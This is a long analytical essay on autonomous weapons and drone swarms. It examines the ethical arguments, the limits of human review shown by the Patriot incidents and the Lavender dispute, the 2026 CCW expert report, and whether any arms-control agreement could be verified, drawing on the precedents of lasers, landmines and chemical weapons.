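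Arkin lists genocidal thinking, collective punishment and strategic usefulness among the reasons civilians die in war, and says these ways of thinking are alien to AI. That is true but irrelevant, because leaders are often the ones who think this way, and a weapon can carry out their orders without having their motives.

The refusal argument depends on how many people must cooperate. If one loyal operator approves the attacks of 96 drones, a human has approved every shot, but only one person could have refused. Requiring human approval therefore gives protesters little protection unless the approval is spread among many people. Rules for armed conflict alone would not be enough either, because the law of war does not usually apply to police who fire on a demonstration.

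### Pauses that limit accidental escalation

Scharre opens *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, with the night of 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites gave warning of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the alarm was false. By his later account, he doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles, a judgement he could not have drawn from the satellite data.

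Cases like this are the basis for the argument that people can stop an accident from growing into a war. Automated forces may respond to a false alarm, or to each other, before any leader knows what is happening. A person who has to approve the response may notice that something doesn't fit, or give the other side time to explain.

A simple model shows how much a pause for human judgement could matter. Suppose one mistaken attack starts an exchange in which each attack provokes *r* more on average. The expected total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1 and has no limit otherwise. If *r* is 0.9, the expected total is ten attacks, including the first. If people stop half of the responses, *r* falls to 0.45 and the total to about 1.8.

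People can also raise *r*, because they get angry and want revenge. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, the Soviet military shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people, and human decisions did not prevent it. A pause helps only if the person uses it to learn something, or at least has no orders to retaliate automatically. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, some pauses will be too short to be useful.

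A ship's crew that pauses to think about an incoming missile may lose the ship, and destroying the missile is unlikely to start a war by itself. The argument for a pause is much stronger when the target is a crewed ship or aircraft during a crisis and the two sides are not yet fighting. Between armies that already exchange thousands of strikes a day, one more mistaken attack on a truck will rarely change the course of events.

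### Which weapons the arguments rule out

One way to separate objections to all autonomous weapons from narrower ones is to ask how much of each objection would still apply if the weapon never misidentified anything, and how much if it attacked only equipment with nobody inside.

| Argument | If the weapon never misidentified a target | If it attacked only uncrewed equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal judgement | Weaker, though someone must still judge harm to bystanders | Applies where civilians or their property are nearby |
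| Responsibility | Much weaker | Applies if a bystander dies |
| Dignity | Unchanged | Does not apply |
| Refusal | Unchanged or stronger | Hardly applies |
| Escalation | Weaker, since correct strikes can also escalate | Applies mainly in a crisis between states |

None of the five arguments rules out every autonomous weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles far from civilian traffic is compatible with all five, provided that its crew understands it. Campaigners who object to autonomy in itself would need another argument against such a gun.

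All five objections apply to a drone that searches a town for people. Better software would answer some of them, but not those about dignity and refusal. This is a good reason to treat attacks on people separately, as the Red Cross proposes, rather than wait for the technology to improve.

The hardest case lies between them, and it is also where autonomy has its clearest military value. A drone that hunts crewed military vehicles behind heavy jamming, in countryside that civilians have left, raises few legal problems that depend on context. People can test it and be held responsible for it, and it is unlikely to escalate a war already under way. The main remaining objection is that no person has considered the crew. An army that already shells such vehicles from 20 kilometres away will probably not find this decisive, but it would still need good evidence that the civilians have left.

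## What makes human control real or nominal

Even when a rule requires a person to approve every attack, that person's control depends on what they can find out before approving it and whether they would notice a mistake. Armies can estimate some of this in advance, starting with how much time the person will have.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose 100 drones search an area and each proposes a target every five minutes, or 20 a minute in total. A single reviewer has three seconds for each proposal, barely enough to take in a shape on a screen. If each proposal needs 20 seconds, one minute's proposals take 400 seconds of work, so the army needs seven reviewers.

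| Time per proposal | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 7 |
| 1 minute | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 200 |

These are minimums, because they assume that proposals arrive at an even rate. If proposals arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed with an average of 20 seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 50 seconds for one of the seven reviewers to be free. A lorry moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels more than 800 metres in that time. With nine reviewers, the average wait falls below three seconds. An army that employs only seven will have a permanent backlog, which reviewers can most easily clear by checking each proposal less carefully.

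The arithmetic is the same for a person on the loop, who can only watch and stop attacks. If the drones begin 20 attacks a minute, one supervisor has three seconds to consider each. But the consequences of overload are more serious than when each attack needs approval. An army that requires approval misses targets when its supervisor falls behind, whereas here the attacks go ahead and people can die in strikes that the supervisor would have stopped.

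Adding reviewers allows more time for each decision but does not give them the knowledge to judge it. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) says that meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the system reaches its decisions, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise what the system proposes. It concludes that operators of air defence systems, who often have only a time-limited veto, lack these. A reviewer who sees only the picture that produced the match is in a similar position, because they have nothing to check the software's result against.

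When most proposals are wrong, the quality of review matters a great deal, even if a human approves every strike. In the earlier example of a city, the software flagged 9.5 lawful targets and 19.8 other objects. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong flags, about 4 of the 13.5 attacks they approve are on wrong objects. If they catch only 20 percent, about 16 of 25 are.

An army can't tell attentive reviewers from inattentive ones by their approval rate, because a high rate could also mean that the software is excellent. It could test reviewers in training by mixing in target proposals it knows to be false and counting how many they reject. Such tests need staff, and most posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office were vacant when government auditors examined it.

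### What experiments show about supervision

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

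People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, however, because the advice was often right. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct rounds out of five when guessing would have produced 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often people rely on it too much.

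Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public group.

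Those percentages understate automation bias because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The paper estimates that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3 percent of their answers and the public in 18.2 percent. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly took this into account.

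Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they take as a sign of excessive distrust. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 trials altogether, and the paper counts 1,592. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would be recorded as having rejected good advice.

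People can still die when operators distrust an automated system. According to the same paper, the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner after rejecting their Aegis system's correct identification of it as civilian.

There are several reasons to expect reviewers of a real swarm to do worse than the cadets. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas a reviewer would normally see a box already drawn around the target. The cadets judged ten aircraft, while a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each proposal would judge 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. The experiment also couldn't measure how often people miss something because the machine didn't flag it. But real reviewers would know that lives depended on their answers, and they could have much more practice.

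Research outside the military gives some support to both expectations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects more severe.

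Even trained people can start overriding warnings out of habit when they see them too often. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often halted with an unexplained error message until its operator pressed "P" to proceed. Because the errors were common and rarely meant anything, operators restarted the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. When it did malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

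### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing Kevin Main and David Williams, and a US Navy F-18, killing Nathan White, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

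In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, describes how it shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. Patriot had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, so the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* adds that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on an object it had misidentified, so requiring human approval did not prevent the attack.

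After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer directing the battalion's defence ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The first available launcher fired at once and, with no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

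The commanders had added a human check, and the officer had used it. But he either didn't know or had forgotten that his order would work as an order to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. Longo uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on whoever is nearest to the machine.

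The crews' training was a large part of the problem. Patriot was regarded as a success in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army afterwards reduced the training and experience of its operators. CSET reports that official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and that reviewers later criticised the training for its "rote drills". General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence artillery, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

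Other investigators emphasize the machine's role. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. Ding (2024) argues that software decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the accidents, though he accepts that people also made errors. These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Better training helps operators doubt a false track, but it is a poor substitute for redesigning controls under which an order to get the system ready can cause it to fire.

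After the F-18's loss, the Air Force went to the other extreme and barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval, so the decision, Hawley says, essentially removed Patriot from the fight. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles for it to stop.

### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Anonymous intelligence officers said reviewers might spend about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

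Whoever is right, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people ordered the strikes. It is therefore a useful test of what a human in the loop contributes. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review 180 names an hour. If the reviewer checked only the target's sex, more time would hardly have helped, because a male teacher whom the software had mistaken for a militant would still pass that check.

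Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, that the account of reviews lasting only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected how uncertain a match commanders were willing to accept. The footnote doesn't settle the matter, and both explanations may be partly true. If commanders accept weaker matches, the list gets longer, and reviewers have less time for each name even though weaker matches need more checking.

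A commander can weaken human approval without changing the rule that requires it, by loosening the threshold at which software names someone as a target. Suppose a team has 100 hours for reviews. With a strict threshold, the software produces 1,000 names, of which 5 percent are wrong, and the team can spend six minutes on each. With a looser threshold, it produces 3,000 names, of which 15 percent are wrong, so the team has two minutes for each and has to find 450 mistakes instead of 50.

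Records of what reviewers saw, how long they looked and how many names they rejected would show which account of Lavender is closer to the truth. The public has had to rely on anonymous officers and official statements.

### Controls that don't require approval of each strike

If reviewers can't keep up with a swarm, an army can restrict what the swarm may do. The main options differ in what they require of the person responsible, and several work without a radio link.

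| Control | What the person must know | If the link fails | Military advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited area | What is in the area and what could enter it | Still works if the drones know where they are | Targets just outside the boundary |
| Limited duration | How quickly the situation could change | Still works | Targets that appear later |
| Limited number of attacks | How many strikes the mission needs | Works if each drone has a fixed share | Any targets that remain |
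| Limited target types | Which civilian objects resemble the targets | Still works, with the same recognition errors | Disguised or unusual targets |
| No people as targets | Who may be inside or near the objects | Still works, but bystanders remain at risk | Autonomous attacks on foot soldiers |
| Approval by group | Exactly which objects belong to the group | Works while the group stays together | Targets that leave the group |
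| Means to stop | What the drones are doing now | Fails, unless the drones break off by themselves | Attacks through jamming, if they do |

Limits on where and for how long drones can operate let a person concentrate on a small area for a short time. These limits depend on accurate navigation, because a drone pushed two kilometres off course by false satellite signals may apply the boundary in the wrong place.

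A limit on the number of attacks reduces the damage from a fault that every drone shares, though it doesn't make any single strike more accurate. If 100 drones all mistake a certain kind of lorry for a rocket launcher, a limit of five attacks means they can destroy at most five lorries before somebody can check the results. If the drones can't keep a shared count, the army can enforce the limit by arming only five of them.

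The effect of a limit on target type depends on what the target profile matches, not on its label. Designers have a reason to make profiles broad, because broad profiles miss fewer real targets. Bode and colleagues note that profiles therefore typically include unintended targets. A commander who has authorised attacks on "armoured vehicles" needs to know whether the profile also fits an excavator.

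A swarm that is barred from targeting people can still kill them, because a strike on a tank may kill its crew and a family sheltering behind it. To protect the family, the drone would also have to break off its attack when it detected people nearby, but soldiers could then protect a tank by standing next to it. An army may accept that drawback in a town but not at the front.

Approving targets as a group can improve human judgement as well as save labour. A reviewer with 400 seconds could spend 20 seconds on each of 20 vehicles, or all 400 studying the column they form, including where it came from and what else is on the road. But one decision then covers every vehicle, and nobody checks each one separately, so the reviewer might miss an ambulance in the column.

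The ability to call off an attack is useful only if the order can reach the drone in time. Suppose a drone takes 15 seconds to reach a target after choosing it. A supervisor needs eight seconds to notice a bus beside the target and four to decide, and the order takes two seconds to reach the drone. That leaves one second to spare, even if the supervisor was watching that drone from the start. A single command that stops the whole swarm is easier to use, but it also stops lawful attacks, so a supervisor may hesitate to give it.

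If jamming blocks an operator's order, the drones follow the rule their designers gave them for lost contact. If that rule is to break off, the enemy can defeat the attack with a jammer, so the right rule depends on what the drones might hit if they carry on.

### The same standard at sea, on a road and in a street

Patriot's automatic mode shows that the right degree of automation depends on the setting. According to Hawley, its designers adapted the firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. He considers that degree of automation entirely appropriate for Safeguard, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is much more cluttered and misidentification is considerably more likely.

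A reasonable standard for any swarm is that, at the moment of each strike, someone has good, current reasons to believe it is lawful. This standard is weaker than the philosophers' conditions of tracking and tracing, but easier to apply. How long the reasons stay current depends on the location.

A simple model, again with invented numbers, illustrates the difference. Suppose scouts confirm that an area contains no civilians, and civilians then enter it at random, with an average gap *g* between arrivals. The probability that none has arrived after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*g*). If a commander accepts at most a 5 percent chance that a civilian arrives before the attack ends, the attack can last up to about 0.05 × *g*.

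| Place | Average gap between arrivals | Longest attack | Chance of an arrival within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 50 hours | About 2½ hours | 2% |
| Country road | 2 hours | About 6 minutes | 39% |
| City street | 10 seconds | About half a second | Almost 100% |

The software may recognise an arriving vehicle as civilian and not attack it. If it would wrongly attack one arrival in 50, and the commander accepts a 5 percent chance of a wrong attack, each period becomes about 50 times longer. That allows five days at sea and five hours on the road, but still only 26 seconds in the street. These periods are too long, because they ignore harm to civilians who are close to a lawful target.

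#### Drones over open sea

When a commander sends drones to attack enemy warships in a stretch of open sea where a patrol aircraft has checked the shipping, limits on area, duration and target type can be enough for real human control. The commander needs to know which civilian, neutral and friendly ships could reach the area while the drones are there, and whether the target profile distinguishes warships from large merchant vessels. If jamming cuts the link, the drones can continue until they reach their time limit.

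The army loses little by accepting these limits. It has to patrol the area first, and it can't pursue a ship that leaves.

How long an attack can last depends on the amount of civilian traffic, not on the type of water. Under the model, an attack can last about 90 seconds in a strait that a civilian ship enters every half hour. The commander would then need a live link, a very reliable way to recognise merchant ships, or a warning that had actually cleared the strait.

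#### An armoured column in open country

Suppose scouts find 20 armoured vehicles on a country road. A reviewer can study the column, check it for ambulances and civilian cars, and approve attacking the vehicles as a group. The order would confine the drones to a stretch of the road and allow at most 20 attacks in six minutes. If the link fails during that time, the drones can finish the attack. If a scout checks the column again, that would justify another six minutes.

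Here the limits make the drones noticeably less effective. Some vehicles will leave the road and hide among trees, and the drones will have to let them go unless somebody finds and approves them again. The army could let fewer vehicles escape by establishing that civilians have left the district and that roadblocks are keeping them out. If the gap between arrivals grew from two hours to 50 hours, the drones could search for as long as they can over the open sea.

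#### A city street

Limits set before launch are not enough on an ordinary street, because the situation changes before a drone can get there. Even limits to a small area, a short period and a narrow target profile don't determine who will be walking past. Someone therefore has to check each target just before the strike, using information other than the drone's own match to the target profile, and keep watching until the strike can no longer be called off.

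For human control to be real, the swarm has to work at the reviewers' pace. If a proper check takes a minute and the army has five reviewers, they can handle five proposals a minute, so each drone in a swarm of 100 may propose a target only once every 20 minutes instead of every five. When the drones lose their link to the reviewers, they have to break off the attack.

This gives up much of what makes a swarm attractive. Targets that appear for a few seconds will escape, and defenders with a good jammer can stop the strikes altogether. The drones could still search the street. If they find an enemy position that nobody can check in time, the army can send soldiers, wait for a better view or leave it alone.

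## Whether an international agreement could restrain rivals

An army whose drones must break off attacks over a city when they lose contact will miss some targets, and it would accept this more readily if its enemies were bound by the same rule. The third premise of the competition argument is that no agreement can stop authoritarian states, and the American AI commission assumed as much in 2021. Russia and China have since joined a consensus on a text about autonomous weapons, but the text has no legal force, and the United States was among the governments that resisted stronger wording.

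### The experts' report of September 2026

The text is the final report of the CCW's group of governmental experts (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), which the group adopted on 4 September 2026 after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its main part is a "set of elements of an instrument", provisions that states could later put into a treaty or non-binding guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirm that the law of war applies to such weapons. They require "control and human judgement" to ensure that attacks comply with the law, list ways to reduce risks over a weapon's life, and keep responsibility with people.

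The requirement of control is loose. Italy told the same meeting that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". On the day the group adopted the report, Turkey said for the record that the wording doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use (United Nations transcript). That reading could allow even a V2U that nobody can call back. The Red Cross welcomed the principle but said that the report mostly restates general rules and lacks the operational guidance that people who build and use these weapons need.

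### What the experts cut, and who asked for it

Earlier drafts were stricter. Some of the cuts are a matter of public record, while others rest on anonymous accounts of closed talks.

| Provision | A draft that included it | Evidence for the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature | December 2025 | Red Cross working paper |
| A former paragraph 34, which covered manufacturing among other things | July 2026 | The chair's public explanation |
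| Weapons must be predictable, reliable and traceable | June and July 2026 | Public statements by Brazil, Ireland and Norway |
| People must check targets that AI has identified | The text under discussion on the last day | Unnamed people and documents |

The chair removed the former paragraph 34 himself, a day before the end. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might have weakened duties states already have (United Nations transcript of 3 September). So last-minute pressure on 4 September doesn't explain every loss, though it does seem to explain the most important ones. Armenia was still praising the draft's safeguards on reliability on 3 September, and they were gone by the time the group adopted the report.

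According to the ICRC paper, the July draft would also have prohibited using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Brazil regretted the loss of this prohibition and pointed out that it follows from existing law. Removing it therefore doesn't make a swarm whose behaviour nobody can predict any more lawful, but states have lost an agreed sentence they could have cited against one another. Norway noted the loss of another provision, which required a person to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. That would have applied directly to drones that switch from searching to attacking.

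The evidence about who demanded the cuts is weaker. Austria complained of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had brought at the last minute, but did not name them. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the detailed account from *The Washington Post*, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The *Post* reported that the UN had switched off its cameras and that civil society observers had been told to leave, so Human Rights Watch may have learned what happened from some of the same delegates. Neither Russia nor the United States answered the newspaper's questions.

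The American delegation had said publicly on 3 September that its remaining concern was a "technical exercise" to make sure the text stated the law accurately. This is compatible with the *Post*'s account, because a government lawyer who strikes out "predictable" for not being an agreed legal term still removes the safeguard. It is fairly safe to conclude that Washington and Moscow both pushed for weaker wording. It is less certain that they removed the human check on AI-identified targets, because that claim depends on the *Post*'s sources, and Brazil, Ireland and Norway didn't include it when they listed the losses a week later.

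### Positions before the Review Conference

At the preparatory meeting, Russia repeated that it saw no need for any new restriction. The United States asked for several more years of expert work, with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law, but didn't reject an instrument outright. India also wanted more time and warned against "stigmatization" of new technologies. China's statement of only a few sentences asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which didn't commit it to anything.

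European states were divided. Austria, Ireland and Norway wanted negotiations to begin, and Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. Britain and Germany spoke of building on the consensus without calling for a treaty. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate "a future instrument" but accepted that others might disagree. This is hard to reconcile with the later report that France opposed a new binding law, unless the instrument it had in mind wasn't binding.

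The Red Cross wanted a binding protocol and proposed wording to ban autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. One of the Red Cross's reasons was that police forces, armed groups and criminals might otherwise acquire weapons that hunt people.

Support for negotiations has grown. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted new law in December 2021, when Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to block talks on it. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. A similar resolution a year earlier received 156 votes, according to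 Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, but it only asked the experts to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly).

Voting for a General Assembly resolution is easier for a state than committing to a treaty, because the resolution isn't binding. The majority also can't use such a vote to overrule the minority in Geneva, where the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) operates by consensus and a single objection can block a decision.

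### Two more years

The Review Conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (NetNewsLedger, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of such negotiations, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The United States was among the countries that opposed negotiations.

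The conference agreed instead that the experts should spend two years drawing up an instrument. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The group has a mandate to write a complete instrument for the first time, but the states that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 can object to "binding" in 2028, and armies remain free to use the weapons as before in the meantime.

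### Why software is hard to inspect

Even a binding agreement would do little to reassure a government that couldn't tell whether its rival was complying. Inspectors usually verify arms agreements by counting or measuring objects, such as missile launchers or tonnes of nerve agent, but human approval of an attack is a step in a program. For example, a drone might send its operator a picture and attack if the operator presses a key. A programmer can change the program so that the drone also attacks if no answer arrives within two seconds. The drone could then attack without human approval, although its appearance, weight and flight would be unchanged.

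Software can also be changed quickly. A team in the American swarm trials could update 50 robots within minutes, so a unit could pass an inspection and be running different software later that day. By contrast, a country that has destroyed its nerve gas needs months or years to replace it.

Inspectors could probably detect forbidden software in a large stock of drones by examining a small sample. If 1 percent of 10,000 drones carried the software, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those drones. But if the army planned to install the software on the first day of a war, inspectors could examine all 10,000 in peacetime and find nothing.

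Inspectors would also have to read the software, but Turkey insisted in September that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. States are understandably reluctant to do so, because a rival who learns what a target profile contains can disguise its vehicles to avoid matching it. Even reading the code might not show whether a weapon's use would be legal, since the same search program could be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a market.

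Poor verification makes restraint harder to sustain, even between governments that would both prefer it. In the repeated game described earlier, where each state sees every violation at once, restraint lasts if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If a violation has only a one-in-ten chance of being detected in each round, that threshold rises to five-sixths.

### Logs, visible limits and investigations

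One proposed remedy is to keep a record of each attack that nobody can alter without detection. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a version of this in 2013. The army would record who approved the attack, when, and on what information. A computer would then calculate a short code from the record, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. The army would send only the hash to an international body and keep the record secret. After a suspicious strike, the body could ask for the record, recalculate the hash and check whether the two hashes matched.

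This would stop an army from inventing an approval after the event, but not from faking one at the time, since a program could give the approval instead of a person. The timing might expose crude fakes, for example if 5,000 approvals had each come 0.3 seconds after the drone's request, but a careful cheat would vary the delay. A government could also refuse to open its records. A drone with no communications link can't send back a record of what it saw, although the army would still have the launch order, the search area and the target profile.

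Logs would be most useful to a government that wants to prove it followed the rules or check that its own officers did, and much less useful against one that has decided to cheat.

Rules about features that outsiders can see are easier to check. A treaty might require every armed drone that searches for targets to carry a working receiver, so that somebody can call it off. The V2Us without modems would have broken such a rule. However, a receiver in the wreckage wouldn't prove that anyone had been monitoring the drone, and a drone without one may have been flying to fixed coordinates. The target can help show whether the drone was searching. If a drone with no radio or cable flies 20 kilometres and hits a moving lorry, it almost certainly found the lorry itself, because coordinates set before launch can hardly explain the hit.

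A ban on certain *uses* would be easier still to verify, because investigators could look at what the drones hit. If a treaty prohibited autonomous attacks on people, or any autonomous attack in a town, a state could attribute a single drone strike on a market to a human pilot or a fault. It would be very hard to explain away twenty drones without receivers that dived at pedestrians on different streets. However, investigators would detect violations only after people had died, and a state could still build and store the weapons.

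Investigators would need access and some independence. In the Zaporizhzhia case, a neutral team that had examined the drone's computer would have been more convincing than Ukrainian officials. The team wouldn't have needed Russia's permission, because Ukraine held the wreckage. Additional Protocol I already set up a suitable body, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, but it normally needs the consent of the states concerned, and Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019. A new agreement could let the state where a drone fell invite investigators without other states' consent.

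Encryption will make drone attacks harder to investigate. Investigators who can't read a drone's software could still establish whether it had a receiver, what it struck, whether the target was moving and how many similar drones behaved the same way. That evidence would rarely be enough to convict an operator, but it might well show that a state was breaking a rule about how drones may be used.

### Blinding lasers, landmines and chemical weapons

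Earlier agreements give some idea of when states keep rules of this kind.

| Weapon | What armies gave up | How others could detect violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Very little | Injured soldiers; no inspections | Rule has held |
| Anti-personnel mines | A cheap way to slow infantry | Mines in the ground; reports from states | Large effect on members, several of which left when Russia threatened them |
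| Chemical weapons | Some value against unprotected people | Inspections, residues and victims | Huge stocks destroyed; some governments cheated |

#### Blinding lasers

In 1995 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing such weapons and China had one on sale, the ZM-87. Both countries eventually joined the ban, as did Russia. The protocol has no inspectors, but no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

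Armies gave up little under the protocol banning blinding laser weapons. They kept the lasers they valued for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, and the protocol exempts blindness that these cause by accident. Most generals also wanted to protect their own soldiers from being blinded. China has suggested this protocol as the model for the very narrow ban on autonomous weapons that it proposes. The precedent shows that Beijing can give up a weapon it has already built, but only when it has little use for it.

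#### Landmines

The landmine ban is a harder test, because mines are useful. In 1996 the CCW parties could agree only to restrict them. Supporters of a full ban then negotiated a separate treaty outside the CCW, which they signed in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost stopped. Even the United States, which never joined, used almost none in its wars over the next two decades.

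Russia's invasion of Ukraine put the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, under the kind of pressure that the competition argument describes. Russia laid mines across huge areas. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, citing the Russian threat. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty doesn't let a state at war complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

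This is probably the best historical evidence for the competition argument. An authoritarian state ignored a humanitarian rule, and neighbouring democracies gave the rule up. But they left after more than a decade of membership, and in some cases two, during a major war nearby. Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay, and most members far from Russia had no reason to leave. Russia's behaviour put pressure on its neighbours, but the treaty survived.

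#### Chemical weapons

Bans on chemical weapons have had mixed results. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which the wording arguably didn't cover, and Britain responded with gas five months later.

In the Second World War, both sides in Europe had large stocks of poison gas but didn't use them on the battlefield, mainly because each expected retaliation and because gas was awkward for advancing armies. Italy and Japan did use gas around that time, in Ethiopia and China, against people who couldn't reply in kind. Iraq later gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens.

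The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention added inspectors, who have verified the destruction of all the stocks that members declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Russia held the largest share. Britain holds Russia responsible for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which indicates that it kept some capacity. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and handed over the stockpile it had declared, but it went on using chemical weapons, and the convention's investigators have blamed Syrian forces for several attacks.

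International agreements can partly restrain authoritarian states. Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under inspection, and cheating on the scale of the Salisbury poisoning is much less dangerous to another army than the old arsenal was. But this restraint depended heavily on inspection, and there is no equivalent inspection for drone software.

#### How autonomous drones compare

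These cases suggest that states keep a rule when the weapon adds little, when they have a good substitute, or when they fear that the enemy will retaliate with the same weapon. They break it when they are desperate or when the victims can't retaliate.

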